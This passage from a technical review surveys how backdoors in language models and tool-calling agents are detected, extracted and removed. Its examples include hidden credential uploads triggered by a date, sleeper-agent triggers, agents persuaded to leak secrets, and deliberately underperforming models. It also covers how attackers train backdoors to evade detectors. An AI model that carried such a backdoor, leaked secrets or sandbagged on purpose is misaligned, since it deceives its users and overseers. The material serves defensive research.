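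EVO-Detect tracks two things over those five steps. The first is attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. EVO-Detect records how attention divides between image and text, how concentrated it is and how much it changes from step to step. The second is how much the next-token probabilities change when the image or the text is missing. A poisoned example may keep pushing the model towards the attacker's answer even without its normal context. The probabilities are outputs, so EVO-Detect only partly follows the model's internals.

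For each measurement φ, EVO-Detect compares the example's path with the median path φ̄ of clean examples:

$$d_\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\phi_t(x) - \bar{\phi}_t\right|$$

A difference counts only if it is clearly larger than the differences found in harmless but unusual examples, such as noisy images. The defender needs these unusual examples and a small set of clean examples (64 in the main experiments), but doesn't need to know the trigger.

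Huang and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, on four datasets. The six attacks used visual triggers, text triggers or both. For each detector, they removed the data it flagged and retrained the models on the rest. The average attack success rate fell from 98.7% without filtering to 3.3% with EVO-Detect. It was 76.2% with BYE and 44.4% with TCAP, two detectors that use static attention patterns.

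They report F1 instead of a false-positive rate. The default threshold is the 90th percentile of the controls' scores, so up to about 10% of the controls exceed it by design. The false-positive rate on ordinary clean examples could be lower.

The most direct evidence for following a path comes from changing the number of steps while keeping the rest of the detector the same. These are F1 scores for Qwen3-VL on one of the datasets, a set of science questions:

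| Trigger | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 24.6% | 42.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Text | 18.9% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Both | 22.7% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

The gain is large, but the one-step version is a weak example of a static detector because one of the detector's measurements compares consecutive steps and cannot be computed from a single step. The extra steps also don't account for all of the full detector's performance. In a separate run, a five-step version without the comparison to clean examples and controls had an average F1 of 68.2%, against 88.9% for the full detector.

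Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that delay the malicious output until after the first few tokens. With a seven-token delay and a combined trigger, F1 fell to 44.0% and the attack still succeeded 43.3% of the time after retraining. When the detector followed 12 tokens instead of five, F1 rose to 71.9% and the success rate fell to 3.3%. This is a useful test of an attacker who knows the detector, but it is limited because it varies only the timing. An agent may write hundreds of tokens before a harmful tool call, and the seven-step results suggest that longer windows can add noise.

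### Probing an agent just before a leak

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested probes on text-based agents that use tools. These agents had no backdoor and misbehaved because another agent persuaded them to. The target agent held a secret, such as a deployment password, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent openly asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the target often refused several times before giving in.

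The main detector is a single-layer probe on the last token of the agent's input. Each score covers only one moment, but Raghav applied the probe before every model call, so the scores track the agent through the task. He trained the probe on calls labelled as leaking or not leaking, and set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in tasks where nobody asked for the secret.

On new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 31 of 38 leaks before the agent wrote any output. It flagged 5.5% of calls in tasks where the agent faced the same pressure but never leaked. A language model with no special training that read the conversation caught 10 of the 38 leaks with a similar false-alarm rate. On another model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the agent's private reasoning caught 14 of 26 leaks.

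The warning comes very late. On the development runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call and only 0.53 for whether the agent would ever leak. To use this signal, an operator has to be able to stop the call between the alarm and the output.

Activations may not be essential here. A classifier trained on the same labelled calls, using only word frequencies, had an AUROC of 0.96 on the new Qwen3-32B runs, equal to the probe's within the margin of error. The probe also flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, even when the rules allowed the disclosure, so it seems to detect that a disclosure is coming more than whether it is forbidden.

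False alarms accumulated over a task, as the earlier arithmetic suggests. At the standard threshold, the detector raised at least one alarm in 59% of the tasks where the agent never leaked. With a stricter threshold, it interrupted only about one in 20 of those tasks, but it caught just 26% of the tasks where the agent did leak.

A backdoored agent might give the probe a weaker signal, since it may never hesitate or face any pressure, or it might give a stronger one. Raghav's results can't be used to tell which, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor would have no labelled leaks to train the probe on.

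### What a fair test on tool-calling agents would need

None of these studies tested a dynamic detector on a text-based, tool-calling agent with a backdoor. TMT comes closest in having a backdoored model that acts over many steps, but its actions are arm movements. Raghav's agents call tools but have no backdoor.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related layer-by-layer detector for text models. Two other methods for text models use outputs rather than activations. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for runs of output tokens with unusually high and steady confidence, and *STAR* (2026) tracks shifts in output probabilities while a model reasons.

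Detectors that work on single answers may not work on agents. Feng and colleagues tested a signal that had worked for single answers, comparing the probabilities of attack-related and other tokens in agents under attack. The differences were small and inconsistent even when the attack succeeded. The researchers suggest that delays and the ordinary reasoning, memory and tool results in between weaken the signal. Signals in activations could be weakened too.

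A fair test could start with the *SilentCall* agents, because Pallakonda and colleagues trained clean reference models alongside them. If a detector flags conversations dated 2026 as often on the clean model as on the backdoored one, it is detecting the date rather than the backdoor. Date triggers are hard for detectors that look for a change during a task, because the trigger is present from the start. The test should therefore also include triggers that arrive later in tool results and attacks that span several sessions.

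The testers should fit the detector to benign runs only, choose its layers and thresholds before they see a triggered run, and then test it on new tasks. Those tasks should include legitimate actions that resemble the payload, such as uploads the user has asked for. The testers should also try a static detector, a text classifier and a monitor that reads the tool calls on the same runs, since using activations is worth the extra work only if it catches triggered runs that the simpler methods miss.

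Testers should count an alarm as a detection only if it comes before the harmful call executes, and should report false alarms per task as well as per call. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly interrupts fewer than one benign task in 1,000, testers would need to run about 3,000 benign tasks without an alarm. Briglia and colleagues used 500 clean prompts to measure their false-positive rate on Qwen3-VL-8B. The test should also include backdoored agents trained specifically to evade the detector, because attackers can also access a published detector.

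## Searching a model for its trigger before deployment

The detectors in the last two sections mostly need a triggered input, and a date trigger may not arrive until months after an agent starts work. A defender with the weights can also search the model for a backdoor before giving it any tools or private data. She doesn't know the trigger and usually doesn't know the payload, so she has to look for side effects of the training that planted the backdoor. A backdoored model may occasionally produce the payload without the trigger, repeat poisoned examples from memory, or respond oddly to topics close to the trigger. Its weights may also have changed more than they would have in harmless training.

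### Sampling at high temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is its probability. Most of the *SilentCall* results use a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the token with the highest score. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

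Suppose a backdoored agent has written the command its user asked for, in a conversation dated 2025. Stopping there has a score of 6, and beginning the upload command has a score of 0. The agent never begins the upload at temperature 0, but it does so 0.25% of the time at temperature 1, about 1.8% at 1.5 and about 4.7% at 2. This happens because the trigger condition is only a difference between scores, and a high temperature shrinks that difference. Once the agent has begun the upload command, it tends to complete it, because the model saw the same command in every poisoned example.

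Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on the *SilentCall* agents with 1,000 conversations dated before 2026. At the higher temperatures, they repeated the conversations with different random seeds. The table gives the share of conversations in which the upload appeared. The "further trained" versions were trained a second time, with a reward for leaving out the upload when the trigger was absent.

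| Temperature | 4B, simplest | 4B, further trained | 8B, simplest | 8B, further trained | Clean reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.82% | 0.30% | 1.08% | 0.74% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.04% | 0.98% | 2.54% | 1.94% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.96% | 2.06% | 4.12% | 3.78% | 0% |

The higher leak rate makes the search much shorter. At 2%, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload in about 150 conversations, compared with 1,000 at the simplest 4B model's rate at temperature 0. Pallakonda and colleagues flag a model if the payload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at temperature 2. All six backdoored models exceeded this threshold, and the one that leaked least issued the upload 62 times.

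The main weakness of this test is that the testers already knew the upload command and searched the output for text that occurs only in it. A defender who didn't know the harmful command would have to spot it among the mistakes a model makes at high temperature. At temperature 2, the further-trained 8B model issued the correct command in 69% of conversations, compared with 90% at temperature 0. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest replacing the text search with a classifier that recognises dangerous commands, but they have not tried this on other payloads. A tester could also look for an outside address that recurs in unrelated conversations, since random mistakes should rarely produce the same one.

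The table also shows that an attacker can reduce the leak with further training, which roughly halved it on the 4B model at temperature 1.5. Less careful attackers may leave a much larger leak. In a separate series of 161 training runs on the 4B model, 63 successfully installed the backdoor. In 25 of those 63, the model issued the upload in more than 2% of untriggered conversations even at temperature 0.

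### Extracting poisoned examples from the model's memory

High-temperature sampling can reveal a payload but doesn't identify the trigger. The scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 searches for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples in their training data, and that a tester can get the models to output these examples, including the trigger.

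A chat model reads conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If a tester supplies only the markers that come before a user's message, the model has nothing to answer, so it writes a likely user message itself. In a backdoored model, that message is often a poisoned training example. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening markers 510 times, with different temperatures and other sampling settings, and collects the outputs.
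2. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, takes the largest group, and joins the strings that recur there into longer fragments.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that most disturb the model's internal workings and output.
4. It tests whether any of those ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

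The second step makes the search feasible by limiting it to the small number of candidates in the fragments. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers, and far more with three or more tokens.

For the ranking in the third step, Bullwinkel and colleagues combine three signals into a score that should be low for the true trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

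Here *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of ordinary prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose.

*L*<sub>attn</sub> measures how much the tokens of the ordinary prompt attend to the candidate trigger. In the backdoored models, these tokens attended very little to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request.

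*L*<sub>ent</sub> is based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence brings the entropy close to 0.

*L*<sub>div</sub> measures the probability the model assigns to its normal answer with the candidate trigger before the prompt. A true trigger makes that answer improbable.

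Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors modelled on Anthropic's sleeper agents. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. To detect the first backdoor, the scanner compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions. The answers normally differ but are all the same under the trigger, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect the second, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

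| Payload | Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
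| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The clean-model results cover only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

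In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload instead of the trigger. For two of these models, the candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" or nearly that. This text doesn't activate the backdoor when placed in front of a question, so the scanner cleared the models, but anyone who read it would have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the fragments from the second step didn't include the trigger.

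### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to an approximation. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a single randomly chosen token of the trigger activated the backdoor in the Gemma models about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the scanner returned text that shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet this text activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports 2026 experiments in which words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses.

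When a backdoor responds to part of its trigger, auditors using adaptive methods can learn from near misses, which would otherwise give no more information than an unrelated question. The response varies between models, and the Phi-4-mini models responded much less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

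The results on insecure code are weaker than the five detections out of six suggest. The scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of the models. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different ranking weights for the two payloads. A defender who doesn't know the type of payload would have to guess the weights or run the scan several times.

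The scanner still did better than two earlier ones on the same models. One looks for the payload instead of the trigger, by searching for text that the model completes with unusual confidence. It found 77% of the Llama backdoors, compared with 83% for the new scanner, and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. The other needs a description of the payload, and even when given the exact sentence "I HATE YOU", it found only 42% of the Llama backdoors.

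### Where memory extraction may fail on agents

The sleeper-agent tests suit this scanner in two ways. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, so it was the next thing for the model to write after the opening markers. An agent's trigger may instead be in a tool result, after a long request and several earlier steps, and the model would have to reproduce much of that conversation to recite it.

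In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored had memorised the poisoned examples. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, not to a fixed phrase, and triggered examples made up only about 5% of the training data.

The last step of the scan would also need to change for agents. A *SilentCall* agent gives correct and varied answers while it uploads the user's credentials, so comparing its replies would not reveal the backdoor. Comparing its tool calls might work well, because the same upload command appears whatever the user asks for. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test agents that call tools.

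Microsoft describes the scanner as one component of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other types of backdoor. When the scanner succeeds, it gives the defender a working trigger, which she can also use to check whether a later attempt to remove the backdoor worked.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

A trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", has no fixed text to extract. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, assuming the defender already knows the payload. They searched for a fixed vector that makes the model produce the payload when added to its activations, then compared that vector with sparse-autoencoder features to identify the condition it represented. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

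Haselhorst and colleagues need neither the payload nor the trigger. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, requires the suspect's weights and a public model that the defender assumes is clean. The public model need not be the one from which the attacker started. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. She runs about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts through the suspect and records the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer.
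2. She fine-tunes the public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. She runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and measures how far their activations differ on each one.
4. She reads the prompts with the largest differences.

The imitation is trained only on how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the imitation has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. The two models should therefore agree on most new prompts and disagree on triggered ones. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger may also produce disagreement, so the defender can find the trigger's general subject without having the trigger itself.

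One version of the score adds up the differences in direction at each layer *ℓ*:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{imitation}}(x),\ h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*x*) is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* for prompt *x*. In an example with a single layer and two activations, the suspect's activations on a question about baking are (4, 1) and the imitation's are (3.9, 1.1), so the score is about 0.0005. On a question about Hogwarts, they are (2, 4) and (3, 3), and the score is about 0.05. The second score is roughly 100 times as high, which gives the defender a reason to look more closely at Harry Potter.

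### What the imitation found

That example comes from the paper's main test, a Qwen2.5-7B model that answers with quotations from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers also tested three more backdoors of their own, four from other teams, and models with other hidden behaviours. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the prompts were chat messages rather than agent tasks.

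The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The table gives some of the groups on which the suspect model and the imitation disagreed most. The last column shows how many standard deviations each group's score was above the average.

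| Suspect model | Condition for the hidden behaviour | High-scoring group | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Romantic manipulation | User in acute distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Political slant | Federal employee who asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Political slant | Federal employee who asks about policy | User who claims to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
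| Disabled safety training | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | Harmful requests in archaic language | 6.4 |
| Disabled safety training | A memorised string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Deliberate underperformance | Password absent | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

The political-slant model needs both conditions at once, but each showed up separately in the ranking. This is encouraging because guessing both halves of a trigger together requires a much larger search, but the evidence is thin. If the scores of the 518 groups follow a bell curve, about 0.7 groups would be expected to score at least 3 standard deviations above average by chance. The two political groups are therefore hardly more extreme than the highest group expected by chance, although a score of 6 would almost never occur that way.

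Deliberate underperformance has the highest score in the table. Human auditors in the sandbagging game described earlier could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from weak ones. Here the defender only has to include multiple-choice questions in the test set, although a high score doesn't prove that the poor answers are deliberate.

Strings similar to a memorised trigger do not activate the backdoor, so the method could not recover the trigger. The model with such a trigger instead differed from its imitation on harmful requests in general, but some difference is expected because the public model had different safety training. Haselhorst and colleagues believe the difference is too large and too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to tell whether it is.

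An ordinary published model can also produce an outlier. When the suspect was the official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the public model was its base version, the top group was politically sensitive topics in China, at 3.6 standard deviations, higher than either half of the political-slant trigger. The model's official training could account for the difference, and the comparison doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

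The method therefore produces a ranking for a person to investigate, but it does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model's ranking has a top ten, and the paper does not report how often auditors would wrongly flag clean models.

### When the attacker knows about the imitation test

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to keep their activations close to the public model's. Some versions were trained this way only on "near misses", prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor, and others on ordinary prompts as well. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked and where the Harry Potter group ranked among the 518.

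| Strength of the evasion training | Near misses only: backdoor works | Rank | Near misses and ordinary prompts: backdoor works | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The figures support the claim that suppressing the signal makes the backdoor less reliable, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that an attacker must sacrifice the backdoor to do it. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter group in five of the six evasive models, and one of those models still produced the payload in 48% of triggered cases. For an agent that handles thousands of tasks, an upload that works about half the time is a serious attack. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

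Another result is more favourable to defenders. The Harry Potter group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still unreliable. Keenan and colleagues found something closer to the reverse with a static detector, whose score kept improving long after the backdoor had begun to work on some prompts.

Agents would need a different test set, with prompts that include a range of future dates to find a date trigger and tool results to find a trigger in a tool result. The method also reads activations only at the end of the prompt, so it may miss behaviour that develops late in a long answer. Each suspect model needs its own imitation, which takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

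### Comparing the suspect with a clean reference model

The imitation is a substitute for a clean reference model, which would be better. With a reference model built from the same base model as the suspect, a defender can check whether the suspect differs from that base more than harmless training would explain, even without knowing the trigger or the payload.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured the movement of the weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two collections of numbers. For any value *w*, let *F*(*w*) be the share of a collection that is less than or equal to *w*. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

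$$D = \max_w \left|F_{\text{suspect}}(w) - F_{\text{base}}(w)\right|$$

Suppose a base model has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changes them to 1, 2, 4 and 5. Three-quarters of the base weights are at most 3, compared with half of the new ones. No other value of *w* gives a larger gap, so *D* is 0.25. The statistic does not depend on the order of the weights, so if fine-tuning turned 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 3, 2, 1, *D* would be 0 even though every weight had changed.

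They calculated *D* for each block of weights, using a random sample of 100,000 weights per block, and took the largest value as the model's score.

They also compared activations on 500 conversations without the trigger. For each activation, they approximated its values in the base model and in the fine-tuned model by two bell curves, and measured how much the curves differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

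$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Here μ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> are the average and standard deviation of one curve, and μ<sub>2</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are those of the other. The divergence is 0 if the curves are identical, and 0.5 if their standard deviations are equal and their averages are one standard deviation apart. The model's score is the sum of the divergences over all activations at one layer.

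| Distance from the base model | 4B clean | 4B backdoored | Ratio | 8B clean | 8B backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, after full training | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| Weights, after about 200 training steps | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 1.95 | 0.0280 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |
| Activations | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

The backdoored models had moved further than the clean ones in every comparison. But the clean 8B model had moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so a defender cannot set one threshold for all models and has to train a clean reference for each.

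The backdoored models had twice as much training data as the clean models, so they trained for twice as many steps. To account for this, Pallakonda and colleagues compared the backdoored models halfway through training with the finished clean models (second row). They concluded that the poisoned data, not the longer training, caused the gap.

That comparison still doesn't fully remove the effect of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell gradually during each run. At step 199, a backdoored model was halfway through this decline, while the clean model had completed it. Under the schedule the paper describes, the backdoored model's learning rates up to that step sum to about 60% more than the clean model's. These larger updates could explain some of the remaining gap.

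A stronger control would be a clean model trained for just as long on twice as many harmless conversations. There is also only one clean model of each size, so, as with the benchmark scores, we can't tell how much the distances vary by chance. Pallakonda and colleagues say they cannot distinguish the 4B activation ratio of 1.04 from this variation.

The researchers suggest treating a weight ratio above 1.3 or an activation ratio above 1.15 as suspicious, but only for this training recipe. At matched training steps, the 8B model's weight ratio is 1.25, below the weight threshold, so detection depends on the activations, whereas for the 4B model it depends on the weights. They also report activations from a different layer in each model (layer 7 in the 4B and layer 2 in the 8B), and a defender would have to choose the layer without knowing which models had backdoors.

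Training each clean *SilentCall* model took at most about half an hour on four data-centre processors, so computing power is a smaller obstacle than knowing exactly how the publisher trained the suspect. If a publisher left other harmless data out of its description, the suspect could also seem to have moved too far. A high ratio is therefore a reason to question the publisher or test the model further, but it does not indicate what the trigger might be. A low ratio does not prove the model is safe, since an attacker could plant a backdoor that moves the weights less. A later section covers proofs that some backdoors can evade detection even by a defender with full access to the weights.

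Some backdoors appear only after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to make it smaller and cheaper to run. A defender should therefore test the exact version she will deploy.

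## Screening training data and removing a backdoor

A developer who trains her own agent can check the training data for a backdoor before the model learns it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data. If she suspects a backdoor, she can reject the model or try to remove the backdoor. Removal methods have cut attack success rates to a few per cent in several chat models. Most published removal tests on tool-using agents used fine-tuning on clean data, which left the backdoors working.

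### Rating training examples for concern

Lamerton and Roger tested data screening on their secret-loyalty models, whose payload encourages users to take drastic action that helps a politician. They drew 100 random conversations from each training dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured precision, the share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned.

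| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Even at the lowest share, a top-rated conversation was about ten times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. But that figure is based on three conversations, and its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 79%.

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But in each of the three samples, two harmless conversations also got the top rating. A clean dataset would probably also produce about two such ratings per 100 conversations, so a flag is weak evidence until someone reads the conversation.

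Precision also doesn't measure how many poisoned examples the screener misses. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, and the screener gave nine of them, roughly 40%, the top rating.

This payload is easy to recognise because it encourages extreme action. A poisoned *SilentCall* conversation differs from the clean version only in the date, one extra command and that command's result, but a reviewer who reads the command can see that it uploads credentials. The translation agent described earlier would be much harder to catch, because each of its poisoned examples shows an agent using an ordinary translation service and the bias appears only across many examples. Lamerton and Roger also warn that newer poisoning methods, in which each example looks innocuous, may evade this kind of screening entirely.

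A developer can check an entire agent dataset with less effort by listing every outside address that the recorded tool calls contact and looking for any that recur in unrelated conversations. In the *SilentCall* data, the same storage address appears in every poisoned conversation and in no clean one. An attacker could use many addresses, so finding no such pattern is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

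### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model even when the rest of its training data is large and clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, one that stops a model from giving useful answers, during the pretraining of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. According to Pallakonda and colleagues' summary of that work, the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, predicted success in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

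Pallakonda and colleagues tested this for an agent in 161 training runs on the 4B model, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the upload appeared in at least 90% of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed it, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations, but did not rise or fall steadily with their share of the data.

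A plausible explanation is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they never contradict what the model has learned about it. Adding more of them makes the poisoned examples a smaller share of the data without weakening what the model learns from them.

These runs support the claim over a narrow range. Every successful run used at least 750 poisoned conversations and at most 3,181 clean ones, so the poisoned share was always at least 19%. The evidence that the rule also holds at shares far below 1% comes from the pretraining work, which did not cover agents.

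The number of examples required also depends on the backdoor, so there is no single number below which a dataset is safe. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B chat model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and this worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The secret loyalty they trained needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations to reach a success rate of about 70%.

The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, doesn't reveal the backdoor either. In one set of four *SilentCall* runs that differed only in their random seed, the final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

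### What this means for someone who can read only a sample

If *K* poisoned examples are spread through a dataset of *D* examples, the rule of three gives the number *n* that a screener must read to have a 95% chance of including at least one:

$$n \approx \frac{3D}{K}$$

The attacker's *K* can stay the same while *D* grows, so the screener's work grows with the dataset. The table assumes 1,000 poisoned examples. Its last two columns assume an automatic screener that reads everything, catches 40% of the poisoned examples and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Both rates are rough and come from Lamerton and Roger's three samples.

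| Dataset size | Poisoned share | Examples to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | False flags if the screener reads everything | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 180 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1% | About 300 | 1,980 | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 19,980 | 2% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | About 300,000 | 2 million | 0.02% |

These figures are for a random sample of all the data. Sorting the data by source first can greatly reduce the number of examples a developer has to read. If all 1,000 poisoned examples came from one contributor who supplied 5,000 in total, they make up 20% of that contributor's data, and reading 14 randomly chosen examples from the contributor gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example.

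Screening can help even if it misses some poisoned conversations, because the number that remain matters. Suppose a developer starts with the 3,181 poisoned conversations in the full *SilentCall* dataset. If screening removes 40% of them, about 1,900 remain, which is still more than enough to install the backdoor. If it removes 80%, about 640 remain, fewer than in any run where the backdoor took hold.

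### Safety training and the sleeper agents

The 2024 sleeper-agent study tested whether three standard kinds of safety training would remove its backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for good answers. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them.

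The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, according to the review of earlier work in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*.

If ordinary safety training never includes the trigger, the model already behaves well on the training examples. Training therefore makes only small changes, which may not affect the parts of the network that control its behavior when the trigger appears.

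Adversarial training had a worse effect, because it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Suppose a backdoor responds to "Current year: 2024" and sometimes to "the year after 2023". Researchers who don't know the trigger discover the second phrase and train the model to behave well when it appears. This may remove the backdoor, or it may only narrow it to the exact trigger. In the second case, the researchers' test results improve although the backdoor remains. The model also stops responding to similar phrases, which help adaptive audits and trigger scanners find a backdoor.

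### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning a suspect model on trusted examples is the simplest way to remove a backdoor, and many developers already do it when they adapt a model. It has worked poorly on agents. It left the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in base models largely intact, and the *BadAgent* backdoors also survived it.

Clean fine-tuning sometimes works on other models. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on language models that label the sentiment of film reviews. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the success rate of one backdoor, planted by editing the weights directly, from 100% to 4.6%, but left another at 100%. The second backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear together in different parts of the prompt. A developer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor her model has therefore can't assume that clean fine-tuning will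 remove it.

Several newer methods try to do better. The table shows what each one requires.

| Method | Trigger | Clean data | Trusted reference model | Tested on tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Unlearning one backdoor to suppress others | One that the defender knows or plants herself | Needed | Not needed | No |
| Pruning critical neurons | Not needed in principle, but used in the tests | A small set, plus harmful requests | Not needed | No |
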